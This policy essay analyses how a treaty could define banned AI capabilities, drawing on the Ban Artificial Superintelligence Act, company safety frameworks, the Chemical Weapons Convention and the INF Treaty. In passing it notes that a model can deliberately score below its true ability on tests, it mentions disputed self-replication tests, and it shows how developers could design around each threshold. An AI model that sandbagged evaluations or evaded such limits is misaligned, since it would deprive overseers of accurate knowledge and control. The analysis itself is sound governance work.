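Suppose a model finds a way into a well-defended computer network once in every thousand attempts. Harding and Sharadin require reliability, so by their account it lacks the ability to break in on any given attempt. Its occasional successes are still very different from luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every word at random, so it will eventually produce any answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, it would produce a particular ten-word answer about once in 10^47 attempts.

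Harding and Sharadin say that the required reliability depends on the capability, and that for some harmful capabilities a single success may be a concern. A break-in is an example, because the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% in a thousand attempts and 99.3% in five thousand, which would cost $10,000 at $2 an attempt. A clause that states a success rate without a budget therefore does not specify how capable a system must be.

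### Success after cheap further training

Suppose a model can't design a useful AI experiment until somebody trains it on a few hundred examples. Harding and Sharadin treat the result as a new model, because they see no difference in kind between adjusting an old model and training a new one that starts from the old weights. But if the extra training is very small compared with the original training, they take its success as indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. They suggest measuring how hard the ability is to bring out by how much computation the extra training takes.

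A treaty has to cap the amount of further training. Without a cap, the clause would ban even a large network that can do nothing, because unlimited further training could make it as capable as any AI. Drafters could set the cap as a fixed amount or as a share of the original training. With a 1% cap, a model that took 10^24 operations to train could have 10^22 more. A model that took 10^26 could have 10^24 more, as much as the smaller model's entire original training.

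A share suits the philosophical question of whether the ability was already in the model. The parties probably care more about whether a small company or a criminal group could bring the ability out, and a fixed amount is better for that. They would have to lower the amount over time, because each operation achieves more as training methods improve.

### Success with an expert's help

The third case is a model that succeeds only when an expert guides it. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what a user can do with it, and leave the second to another paper. Treaty drafters have to address what a user can do with the model, and the right way to do so depends on the danger.

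For AI research, the parties would want to know how little human work remains, and for weapons, how much the model adds to what people could do anyway, which specialists call uplift. Suppose that trained biologists complete a dangerous procedure 60% of the time on their own and 66% of the time with the model, while people without training go from 1% to 20%. The biologists still succeed more often, but the model raises the untrained people's success rate by much more. A clause that covered any system with which somebody could succeed would cover the model because the biologists can succeed with it, and would cover a good search engine for the same reason.

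### A fuller Clause B

Clause B therefore has to state how reliably a system must succeed, what it may spend, how far somebody may modify it first and how much human help it may have. It also needs a task, the working conditions, and a comparison with what people can already do. A version with all seven might read:

> Clause B (revised). No Party shall develop, or allow anyone under its jurisdiction to develop, an AI system able to complete AI research projects like those in the Annex, each of which would take a qualified researcher about a month. A system has this ability if it would succeed in at least half of such projects with the computers and data that a research laboratory normally has, at no more than the 2026 cost of a qualified researcher, and with no more than two hours of human guidance per project. This includes a system that would meet this standard only after changes to its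 prompt or tools, up to 10^22 operations of further training, or both.

The revised clause contains several numbers, but it still defines the threshold as an ability. "Half" means half of all projects like those in the Annex. Nobody could ever run all of them, so a test on some of them is only evidence of whether a system meets the threshold.

Like Clause A, the revised clause lets a developer aim for the lawful side of each number. A system that needed three hours of guidance per month-long project would be lawful, yet a person working 160 hours a month could use it to direct about 53 such projects in that time, the output of a sizeable research department. Drafters could raise the allowance to ten hours, but one person could still direct 16 projects a month with a system just outside the limit. Each added detail makes the clause easier to apply but also gives a developer something to design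 around, as the test cycle did for carmakers.

### The American bill

Few real drafts are this detailed. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) in the US Congress. The bill, which has not become law, would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the department would have to work with the State Department towards international agreements that ban superintelligence. The bill's wording could therefore end up in a treaty.

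Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the Sanders bill defines superintelligence either as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or as one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

The first definition doesn't specify which people AI systems should be compared with. AI systems already outperform the average adult at mathematics and programming, so it matters a great deal whether "human" means an average adult, a typical professional or the best in the field. The meaning of "most domains" also depends on how the domains are divided. A system that beats people in five of ten domains, including programming, is lawful because five is not most of ten. If a regulator splits programming into three domains, the same system beats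 people in seven of twelve and becomes illegal.

The definition changed before the bill reached Congress. Sanders and Casar's earlier summary, also called *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems whose capabilities "match or exceed" human ones across a "broad range" of domains or tasks. A system that matched people at everything without exceeding them at anything would have been illegal under the summary, but it is lawful if the bill requires a system to exceed human abilities. The summary also covered any system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" such capabilities. This includes systems that need only a little more training, though "easily" doesn't specify how much.

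The second definition specifies only a task. The MIRI draft treaty pairs a very similar definition with a computation limit, and the American bill also has one. Stan reports that the bill would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until the new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules.

The bill also bans certain traits that might come before superintelligence. Del Schlangen criticised this ban in an article on Reason magazine's website in November 2026. As he describes it, the bill treats anything that "could lead to" superintelligence as a precursor and lists six such traits. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.

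That phrase names the task from Clause B and a rough degree, "greatly". It sets no budget, allowance for human help or starting date from which to measure the acceleration. But it does cover two different dangers, which a narrower clause could miss. If AI does a share f of the research in almost no time, and people do the rest at their old pace, the work speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − f)

An AI that does 95% of the work makes research 20 times as fast without replacing the researchers. A ban on full automation would not cover that system, but a ban on AI that can "greatly accelerate" research would.

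Other traits on the list are broader still. Roll Call reports that they include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Harding and Sharadin use deception as an example of a capability and illustrate it with CICERO, a 2022 system from Meta that plays the board game Diplomacy. Taken literally, "the capacity to deceive humans" covers a program that can bluff in a board game.

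### The objection that the terms are vague

Schlangen's main complaint is that the bill could outlaw AI already in use. When Sanders and Casar announced it, they said today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If so, today's models have the first banned trait. Schlangen accepts that people could dispute whether recent progress "greatly" accelerates research, but he doesn't think the word "automate" is open to a similar dispute. He also objects that the bill punishes reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so a developer that misjudged an unclear word might face prison.

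Part of this argument rests on a press release, and a court would give more weight to the bill's own words. But those words are ambiguous, because "automate" can mean automating some of the work or all of it. If automating one step is enough, the bill bans old and harmless software, since researchers have used programs to choose a model's training settings for well over a decade. If only automating the whole process counts, the bill does not ban a system that does nine-tenths of the work, except where "greatly accelerate" applies. Schlangen is right that a criminal law should not allow both readings.

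Supporters have replied that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, a point that Resistbot's petition to Congress, *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, attributes to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The petition adds that by the time anybody can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act.

American courts have differed on how much vagueness a criminal law may contain. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court held that a competition law was not too vague to carry criminal penalties, although it forbids restraints of trade without listing them. Justice Holmes observed that a person's fate often depends on estimating some matter of degree correctly. But in *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered a few named crimes and any other crime that involved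 a "serious potential risk" of injury. The judges objected that nobody could tell how to estimate the risk or how much of it was enough. They had less difficulty with laws that depend on how risky a person's actual conduct was.

By that standard, the weakest words in the American bill are "could lead to". To apply them, a court would have to estimate what a characteristic might eventually contribute to, when experts disagree about how anyone would build a superintelligence. The capacity to automate research is also vague, but it belongs to an existing system, and a court could hear evidence about what that system has done. The reply from ordinary law therefore works for the listed traits, or at least for clearer versions of them, but does little for the general definition.

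Defining the threshold as an ability also works less well in a treaty than in a national law. A phrase such as "restraint of trade" became usable because courts decided hundreds of cases about it. If a treaty has no court, each government interprets the words for itself. A state that wants to continue will say that "automate" means automating the whole process, and its rival will say that automating any part is enough. Neither can prove the other wrong, and the state with the system keeps it while they disagree.

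Another reply is that somebody can add the details later. Under the bill, the new department would write rules with scientific advice from a board, and a treaty could give the same job to its technical body. This answers most of Schlangen's complaint, provided that the details are set before penalties apply. But states would sign without knowing exactly what they had forbidden, and many would hesitate to give a technical body that power. They could reduce the risk by agreeing on the seven details in the treaty and leaving only the figures to the technical body.

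### Thresholds that developers wrote for themselves

AI companies have more practice than governments at describing dangerous abilities in words. Many publish safety frameworks, in which they promise stronger precautions once a model reaches a certain level of ability. These precautions are less restrictive than a ban, and each company decides for itself whether its model has reached that level.

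*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The totals ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and the thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without conditions that anyone could check. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that some of the low scores reflect how young the field is. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 54%.

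Such wording has begun to have legal effects. Stelling and colleagues note that a California law fines companies up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, but that it is unclear what counts as a violation. According to Bello, the European Union's code of practice asks companies to define risk tiers by what models can do and lets each company set its own tiers.

A description of an ability may be rewritten as models improve, as happened with Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Bello recounts that the threshold originally covered a model that could "significantly help" certain groups create and deploy such weapons. In April 2026 the company acknowledged that a new model met that description "under a very literal reading", but said that the model didn't pose the level of risk the threshold was meant to capture. It rewrote the threshold in May.

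Anthropic may have been right about the risk. "Significantly help" has no baseline, so it gets easier to satisfy as models become more useful at everything, including ordinary laboratory work. A verbal definition can therefore catch harmless systems for the same reason that a badly chosen test can. But Anthropic rewrote the threshold itself, and CeSIA, a French non-profit that Bello quotes, objects that a floor each laboratory can move on its own "isn't a floor". Under a treaty, the company could not have rewritten the threshold, and its government would have had to persuade other states that the literal reading was wrong.

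Independent scientists can also disagree about whether a model meets a description. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China found that models from Meta and Alibaba had crossed a "red line" by replicating themselves. The Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had crossed it, Bello reports. The phrase "able to replicate itself" can't settle this dispute because it doesn't specify what tools the model starts with, what obstacles it has to overcome or how often it must succeed. If the definition had included those details, the two groups would at least have been testing for the same thing.

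### Anthropic's finding of November 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos Preview fell short of its threshold for automating AI research. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, the company said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. No decisive test result prompted the change. Anthropic said it had relied on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models.

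The wording of the threshold allowed this, because it covers a speed-up that the company either observes or expects. A clause like this can take effect while a system is still being planned, which partly solves the problem that a ban on an ability applies only once a system exists. But a forecast is much harder for a rival government to check than a system is. Anthropic had little reason to hide its forecast, because the threshold led to precautions and investors are unlikely to punish a company for saying that its research is speeding up. A laboratory that expected its next model to be illegal would have a strong reason to forecast slower progress.

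METR, which had access to internal data, had made a separate estimate five days earlier. According to Reason's summary, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research and development.

The estimate supports the view that AI was speeding up the research, but does not quite show that AI had doubled the pace. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 60% of the increase, the rate without AI would have been 1.4, so AI multiplied it by 2/1.4, or about 1.4. If AI supplied 90% of the increase, it multiplied the rate by about 1.8. Even people who accepted METR's estimate could therefore disagree about whether a clause banning systems that double the pace of research applied. The clause would also have to specify whether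 "the pace" means progress on well-specified tasks, which METR measured, or on all AI research, which is harder to measure.

This is roughly what evidence for a breach of Clause B would look like in practice: a trend, a judgement about its causes, and a forecast, from a developer that had agreed to cooperate. It was enough for a company to accept a duty it had written itself. It probably would not be enough to make a government give up a leading AI system, especially if the other governments could read only METR's redacted report.

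### Limits set relative to people

Many of these thresholds compare AI with people. One advantage is that a standard such as "as good as an experienced researcher" still means something when the tasks have changed, while test suites go out of date. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed a limit relative to people but gave no number.

A number and a date can make an ability threshold easier to check, as an earlier version of OpenAI's safety framework, from April 2025, shows. One of its thresholds for AI self-improvement was a model that helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to those researchers in 2024. A higher threshold included a model that lets the company achieve a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep this up for several months. An outsider with the company's records could check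 the second description fairly well, but for the first they would have to guess how much an imaginary assistant would have helped.

Anthropic's policy in 2025 instead set the threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher. Full replacement is easy to picture, but it can be a late warning. A model that did everything in the job except one task a month would not have met the threshold, even though the company might by then need only a few people to do that task for hundreds of copies of the model.

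The baseline's date matters because the tools people already have include AI. Suppose a treaty bans any system that triples an untrained person's chance of completing a dangerous procedure, and that the chance is 5% with the tools of 2026. The limit is then 15%. If lawful systems raise the chance to 12% by 2029, and the treaty compares each new system with the tools of the day, the limit rises to 36%. A series of systems, each less than tripling the chance, could raise it as high as the technology allows without any of them breaching the treaty.

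Fixing the comparison at 2026 stops this drift. The technical body would have to measure what people could do that year, with the tools they had, before their habits changed. It would also need to keep the results for each kind of person the treaty mentions, because in 2032 it may be hard to find a biologist or programmer who learned the job without AI.

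## The Chemical Weapons Convention's general criterion and its lists

Clause B, the ban on AI systems able to do a described kind of work, needed seven details before anybody could apply it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 and now binding on 193 states, operates with almost none of these details. It bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, including chemicals not yet invented. The ban applies whether or not a chemical is on one of the Convention's three lists, called schedules.

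### Three layers in Article II

Article II of the Convention contains the definitions. The text is on the website of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty.

The first layer defines a toxic chemical by what it can do. It is any chemical that "can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm" to humans or animals through its chemical action on life processes. An explosive that kills by blast therefore doesn't count. Origin and method of production make no difference, so a poison from a plant counts as much as one from a factory. The definition sets no dose, so many useful substances meet it at a high enough dose, including medicines, pesticides and bleach.

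The second layer is the general purpose criterion. Under it, toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them) are chemical weapons unless the holder intends them for a permitted purpose and has types and quantities that fit it. Article II permits four groups of purposes:

- peaceful ones, such as industry, farming, research and medicine
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
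- military uses that don't depend on toxicity, such as rocket fuel
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control

The words about types and quantities matter because intentions are hard to prove. A laboratory that tests gas masks may need a few grams of nerve agent, but ten tonnes would show that testing masks is not its real purpose, even without documents revealing its intent.

The third layer is the schedules, which Article II mentions in a parenthesis as lists of the chemicals that states have picked out for verification. Rautenbach and Kumar, two OPCW officials, confirm in their chapter *Chemical Weapons Convention* that the schedules do not define a chemical weapon. A chemical can therefore be a weapon without being listed, or be lawful even though it is listed.

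Two of Article II's other definitions do refer to the lists. A riot control agent, such as tear gas, has to be a chemical that is on no schedule and whose irritating or disabling effects disappear soon after exposure ends. A chemical weapons production facility is, roughly, a plant that since 1946 has been designed for or used in making either a chemical on Schedule 1, the strictest list, or any other chemical that could serve in weapons and for which the country has no permitted use above one tonne a year. Without the second category, a state could have built a factory for an unlisted poison and argued that it was not a weapons plant.

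### Where the criterion came from

An earlier treaty had failed because it was too specific. The Hague declaration of 1899 banned projectiles designed to spread asphyxiating gas. In April 1915 German troops evaded the ban by releasing chlorine from cylinders in their trenches, as Nonproliferation eLearning's *Evolution of the Norm against Chemical Weapons* recounts.

After the war, diplomats looked for a better approach. The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol* describes how an expert subcommittee at the Washington Naval Conference concluded in January 1922 that nobody could prohibit research that might discover new gases, or restrict the manufacture of gases with growing peacetime uses. The experts also thought that limits could not be based on the kinds of gas or their effects on people. The politicians overruled them and banned the use of gas in war, but the ban did not settle how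 to control substances that industry needed.

Technical committees of the League of Nations worked on this over the following years and proposed regulating the purpose instead of the substance. The full criterion first appeared in a draft treaty for the disarmament conference of 1932 to 1934. The conference failed, but the biological weapons treaty of 1972 and the chemical weapons treaty of 1993 both adopted the criterion.

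### What the schedules add

The OPCW (2019) guidelines base Schedule 1 listing on whether anyone has developed, produced, stockpiled or used a chemical as a weapon, or whether it otherwise poses a high risk to the treaty's purpose. The three schedules differ in the balance between this risk and peaceful use.

| | Risk to the treaty's purpose | Peaceful use | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | High | Little or none | Sarin, ricin, mustard gas |
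| Schedule 2 | Significant | Some, but not in large commercial quantities | Certain flame retardants |
| Schedule 3 | Present | Often in large commercial quantities | Phosgene, used in making plastics |

Even the chemicals on Schedule 1 are lawful for research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes. As Rautenbach and Kumar explain, a state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. It may transfer them only to another party to the treaty, which may not pass them on. Both must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before the transfer. Schedule 3 chemicals may go even to countries outside the treaty if the recipient certifies how it will use them.

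Listing a chemical adds specific duties to the general one. Any company that makes chemicals has to avoid prohibited purposes, but one that makes a listed chemical may also have to report how much it makes and whom it sells to, and let inspectors check.

### Chlorine in Syria

Chlorine is on none of the schedules. Waterworks disinfect drinking water with it, and factories use it in very large quantities. Chlorine at a waterworks is a toxic chemical but not a weapon, because it has a permitted purpose and the quantity is consistent with that purpose, whereas chlorine in a cylinder that a helicopter drops on a town is a weapon. No list of substances could distinguish the two cases, because the chemical is the same in both.

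The law was therefore clear when reports of chlorine attacks came from Syria, which joined the treaty in 2013, but establishing the facts took much longer. According to Kelle's *The CWC at 25* (2023), the OPCW set up a fact-finding mission in 2014 to determine whether attacks had happened. A joint body with the United Nations began to identify those responsible in 2015, but Russian vetoes in the Security Council ended its work in 2017. In June 2018 a majority of the treaty's parties gave the task of identifying those responsible to the OPCW's staff, over the opposition of a small group led by Russia and Syria.

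In its first report, in April 2020, the new team found that the Syrian air force had used sarin or chlorine three times around Ltamenah in March 2017. A year later, it found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian military helicopter had dropped at least one cylinder of chlorine on Saraqib, affecting 12 named people. The parties suspended Syria's voting rights that month.

None of this depended on the schedules. Adding chlorine to them would have forced ordinary companies to file a great many declarations, and the investigators would still have needed to find out who dropped the cylinder.

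### How long it took to list the Novichok agents

Novichoks are nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. On 4 March 2018, somebody used one in the English city of Salisbury to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter. A second poisoning with the same chemical, in nearby Amesbury on 30 June, killed a woman.

Although the agent was not on any schedule, it was a chemical weapon from the start because it was extremely toxic and whoever brought it to Salisbury had no permitted purpose. Britain could therefore accuse Russia of a breach without waiting for the schedules to be amended. Russia denied the accusation.

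Rumours of Novichok agents had circulated for years. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, recounts that the OPCW's scientific advisers considered them in 2011. The published chemical structures contradicted one another, and the advisers could not check which, if any, were real. They also had no verifiable data on toxicity, and this had not changed by 2018. Negotiators can list only chemicals they know well enough to describe, so they cannot list agents that a programme has kept secret.

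The treaty makes its lists easier to change than its main text. According to *Article XV Amendments*, a change to the main text needs a special conference at which no state votes against it, and then ratification by every state that voted for it. A change to the lists follows a shorter procedure:

1. The OPCW's director-general evaluates the proposal within 60 days.
2. The Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, makes a recommendation within 90 days.
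3. The recommendation stands unless some party objects within another 90 days. If one does, the next conference of all the parties decides.
4. An approved change takes effect 180 days after the director-general announces it, unless the states choose another period.

In practice the OPCW counted the Council's 90 days from the proposal, so an unopposed change takes up to 90 + 90 + 180 = 360 days. A single objection can delay the change but can't block it, because the conference can decide by a two-thirds majority.

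The Novichok listing did meet objections. The main dates, mostly from Kelle's account, were:

- **16 October 2018:** The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals.
- **30 November 2018:** Russia proposed five groups of its own.
- **14 January 2019:** The Council recommended the first proposal by consensus, from which Russia dissociated itself.
- **25 February 2019:** The Council voted to reject the Russian package, because one of the five groups did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1.
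- **9 April 2019:** Russia objected to the first recommendation, and Burundi objected to the second.
- **27 November 2019:** The conference approved both proposals, after Russia had dropped the disputed group.
- **7 June 2020:** The changes took effect, the date that the OPCW (2019) gives in its note on the new text.

The listing took 600 days from the first proposal and 27 months from the attack in Salisbury. Objections account for about 240 of those days. This was the first change to the schedules since the treaty began. Conditions were fairly favourable because Russia had itself called for an update in April 2018, so states argued about which chemicals to add rather than whether to add any. A proposal that a powerful state opposed outright might have taken much longer.

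### One chemical or 300 billion

An entry on a schedule can name a single chemical or describe a family of chemicals. The entries describe molecules and never use the word "Novichok", so a state can't avoid the listing by renaming its agent.

The American, Canadian and Dutch proposal described two very broad families. Four parts of the molecule may vary. Two of them have 880 possible forms each, and the other two together have 386,760, which gives

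880 × 880 × 386,760 ≈ 3 × 10^11

or about 300 billion possible chemicals, before counting some further variations that make the number unlimited. Russia's version of the same two families allowed so little variation that it covered seven chemicals. The final schedule uses the broad families and names the Russian chemicals as examples. It also has one new entry for a single chemical and another for two families of a different kind.

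Kelle reports that critics of the broad version objected that some of the 300 billion chemicals might not be very toxic, and that the two families might still leave out dangerous ones. A cut-off score can lead to the same two errors. For chemicals, however, including too many does less harm than including too few. Nobody has ever made most of the chemicals in the broad families, and a company that did need one could still use it for a permitted purpose under the Schedule 1 rules. States could therefore define the families very broadly and do little harm. A ban on AI systems above a certain score would have no such exception, so each system it caught by mistake would be a real loss.

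The second criticism proved right. In August 2020, less than three months after the new entries took effect, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another Novichok agent. The agent combined features of several of the newly listed chemicals but was not on any schedule. Kelle concludes that no list, however long or sophisticated, will ever be complete.

The general criterion covered the new agent, as it had covered the one used in Salisbury. This made the attack illegal but did not hold anyone accountable for it. Russia initially proposed a visit by OPCW experts, who were ready to go, but the visit never took place. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other states questioned Russia under one of the treaty's procedures, and Russia replied with a long set of documents that did not answer the questions.

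### Drugs that act on the brain

Anaesthetics and strong painkillers act on the central nervous system. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* notes that the treaty does not name this group but covers chemicals that cause "temporary incapacitation". A drug that makes people unconscious is therefore a toxic chemical, and it counts as a chemical weapon when used on a battlefield but not when used for a permitted purpose, such as treating hospital patients.

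The general criterion is hard to apply to law enforcement, which is a permitted purpose that Article II doesn't define. In October 2002, Russian forces pumped an aerosol of drugs related to fentanyl into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding more than 800 people. This ended the siege, but more than 120 hostages died, most of them from the effects of the drugs.

One reading of the convention's law enforcement exemption allows police to use only riot control agents. Drugs that put people to sleep do not qualify under this reading, because their effects can last for hours after exposure. Another reading allows other chemicals too, because Article II permits "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes", which makes riot control one example of law enforcement. Opponents of the second reading can point to the requirement that types and quantities fit the purpose. Nobody can control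 how much each person breathes in a crowded hall, so a dose that puts an adult to sleep may kill a child.

The parties at least partly settled the question in December 2021, when their conference decided that using such drugs as an aerosol is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. The decision didn't add any drug to a schedule or change the treaty's text, but it took 19 years and required a vote instead of the usual consensus.

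The dispute here was about the exception, not the description of what the chemical can do. The case also shows that the parties to a treaty without a court can still clarify a vague word if they meet regularly and a large enough majority agrees on its meaning, though the governments that voted against the decision may go on disputing it.

### Who looks for unlisted chemicals

The treaty's ban is general, but its routine inspections depend on what states declare. According to *The CWC at 25*, the OPCW carried out 28 industrial inspections in 1997 and 200 in 2007, and has carried out 241 a year since 2014. More than half of these were at plants that make unlisted organic chemicals above certain quantities, a category that the negotiators added late. Inspections therefore extend beyond the schedules, but they cover declared plants that produce large quantities, not a small secret laboratory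 with an unlisted poison.

This kind of inspection works well for chemicals that states declare. Eight countries declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, and on 7 July 2023 the OPCW certified that all of it had been destroyed. The treaty relies on national enforcement and special investigations for undeclared and unlisted chemicals.

National enforcement is uneven. By September 2022, only 122 of the 193 parties had adopted all the basic legal measures the treaty calls for, the same number as in 2018. Even for listed chemicals, one country's reported exports often don't match another's reported imports. Rautenbach and Kumar attribute this to ordinary causes such as clerical errors and shipments that leave in one year and arrive in the next.

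Officials also have to recognise whether a chemical is listed. A chemist can tell from a molecule's structure whether it belongs to a listed family, but Kelle thinks this is impractical for many of the officials who enforce the rules. Software could do it for them if states agreed on how to test and approve it. If a chemical is unlisted, officials must judge from the circumstances what somebody wants it for.

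The treaty's strongest tool for suspected violations is the challenge inspection, which lets one state have inspectors sent to a site in another. By 2023 no state had requested one. Kelle doubts that an inspection could establish who poisoned Navalny, and expects a request would divide the parties further. For the investigations in Syria, the OPCW and its members created bodies as the need arose.

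Kelle's main recommendation was that the parties reaffirm the general purpose criterion at their May 2023 review conference and make clear that it applies to assassinations as well as wars. The conference ended without an agreed final document.

AI makes the gap between the lists and the ban more important. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a working group of 15 experts, warns that thousands of chemicals related to known warfare agents may be just as deadly but fall outside current controls. It cites a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered the settings of a commercial drug-discovery model, which proposed tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic. These were only predictions, and making a substance is much harder than proposing one, but the experiment suggests that finding candidates no longer requires a large state programme.

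The working group wants the OPCW to use similar tools to map the dangerous chemicals around known agents and find "blind spots" in its verification. None of its 16 recommendations is to add the results to the schedules. That seems sensible, since a list of thousands of untested candidates would be unmanageable for customs officers and very useful to a poisoner. One warning sign the group suggests is somebody acquiring toxic chemicals, or new variants of them, "without legitimate context", which requires a judgement about purpose, as the general criterion does.

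### How far the comparison reaches AI

The general purpose criterion is a poor model for a capability ceiling, though it seems to offer an alternative to test scores. The criterion allows almost any substance for a good enough reason, while a ceiling forbids a system whatever its owner wants it for, including medical research. Even Schedule 1, the strictest part of the chemical treaty, permits up to a tonne of the most dangerous poisons for approved purposes. A treaty that banned AI systems above a certain level of ability would therefore go further than the chemical treaty.

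Whether an AI treaty should go further than controlling purposes depends on the source of the danger. A flask of nerve agent does nothing until somebody opens it, so controlling purposes makes sense for chemical weapons. A similar rule could work for AI if the worry is that criminals will use it to attack power stations. But Scher and colleagues fear systems that act against everyone's wishes, including their owner's, and a developer's good intentions don't protect against that.

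The check on quantities would also be weaker for AI. A laboratory with ten tonnes of nerve agent cannot credibly claim that it only tests gas masks. A developer with one copy of a model can make ten thousand, so inspectors could infer little about its plans from the number it holds. They could count the chips available to run the copies, but large companies have many innocent reasons to own chips.

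Clause B more closely resembles the definition of a toxic chemical. Both depend on what a thing can do, regardless of how it was made or whether anyone had thought of it when the treaty was written. A new nerve agent meets the definition without an amendment, and a new kind of AI system with the forbidden ability would likewise meet Clause B.

The convention can define toxic chemicals loosely because it exempts those intended for permitted purposes. The phrase "can cause death" specifies no dose, so it covers many ordinary medicines, but pharmacists can still hold them because medical use is permitted. Clause B has no such exemption, so its description of the ability must itself exclude the systems that the treaty doesn't need to ban. That is why it needs a success rate, a budget and the other details. Drafters who copied the brevity of the toxicity definition without the exception for peaceful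 purposes would ban far too much.

The schedules list specific substances, which chemists can identify reliably. After the Salisbury attack, several laboratories chosen by the OPCW independently analysed samples and confirmed the chemical that Britain had reported, though Russia continued to deny responsibility. Unlike a molecule's identity, the test score in Clause A depends on how hard testers try to bring out a model's ability, and a model can deliberately score below that ability.

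The true counterpart of a schedule would be a list of particular AI models, which inspectors could recognise from their weights. The list would be easy to apply, but a little further training would evade it by changing the weights, so that the new model is no longer on the list. The nerve agent used to poison Navalny was likewise not on the schedules, whether or not the poisoners chose it for that reason. A test score is harder to evade in this way because it applies to any model that takes the test, but it is also much harder to measure.

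The lists and the score also have different legal effects. A chemical that is on no schedule can still be a weapon, but a system that scores below 50% is lawful under Clause A. This matters most while a list or a test is out of date. An unopposed change to the schedules can take 360 days, and the Novichok listing took 600. At the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, the length of task that AI systems can complete would grow about tenfold in 360 days and more than fortyfold in 600. The delay was tolerable for chemical weapons because the treaty's general ban applied throughout. If the parties to Clause A took as long to replace an outdated test, they would have no other rule in the meantime. An AI treaty could, however, also pair a list of tests with a general definition.

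## Missile and nuclear-test treaties that chose between tested and possible performance

Arms control negotiators faced a similar choice during the Cold War. A treaty can limit the range a missile has reached in flight or the range it could reach with a full tank of fuel. The United States and the Soviet Union tried both approaches, once in the same paragraph of a treaty.

### Two measures of range in one treaty

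The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with a "range capability" of 500 to 5,500 km, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. Article III banned the two countries' existing missiles by name, including the Soviet SS-23 (Reagan Library, 1987). According to NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, the Soviets held that the SS-23 had never flown 500 km in a test. It was still illegal, because the treaty banned every missile on the list regardless of its test record.

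Article VII defined the range of any other ballistic missile as the maximum "to which it has been tested", and the range of any other cruise missile as the distance it could cover "in its standard design mode flying until fuel exhaustion". If a country built one missile of each kind, both able to fly 800 km, and never flew either further than 450 km, the treaty would ban only the cruise missile.

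The cruise missile rule works like Clause B, which bans AI systems that have a described ability. The ballistic missile rule is closer to Clause A, which bans systems that reach a set test score, but it counted whatever flights a country chose to make instead of specifying a test. An equivalent AI treaty would count only scores that developers had already obtained.

*Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, a 2019 report by the US Congressional Research Service, gives a technical reason for the difference. A ballistic missile follows a predictable arc, so another country can measure its range fairly easily. A cruise missile flies like an aeroplane. It can turn and end its flight with fuel left, and its range depends on its height and route. One observed flight is therefore weak evidence of its maximum range, and analysts also need estimates of its weight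 and fuel.

A tested-range rule would also have been easy to evade with a cruise missile. Its builder could fly it for 400 km, measure how fast the engine burned fuel, and estimate with some confidence how far the remaining fuel would take it. A builder would probably learn less from short flights of a ballistic missile, since a longer range means a faster and hotter descent.

### Missiles that the tested-range rule allowed

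In 1988, before approving the treaty, American senators asked whether its ballistic missile rule would let the Soviet Union test a missile once beyond 5,500 km and then develop it for shorter distances. The chief American negotiator, Maynard Glitman, confirmed that a single such flight would put the missile outside the treaty. The State Department later qualified his answer in a letter. If the long flight had used a different configuration, such as fewer warheads, the version flown at shorter range could count as a new missile. The department didn't say in the letter whether the Soviet Union agreed.

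Two decades later Russia tested a ballistic missile called the RS-26 in much this way. The first flight failed in 2011. In May 2012 the missile flew about 5,800 km, only 5% beyond the treaty's upper limit, and in the next two tests it flew 2,050 km. Some analysts suspected that Russia wanted the missile for targets in Europe or Asia at the forbidden distances. Others pointed out that the shorter route ended at a site with missile defence radars, which gave Russia an innocent reason to choose that route. The United States never declared the RS-26 a violation.

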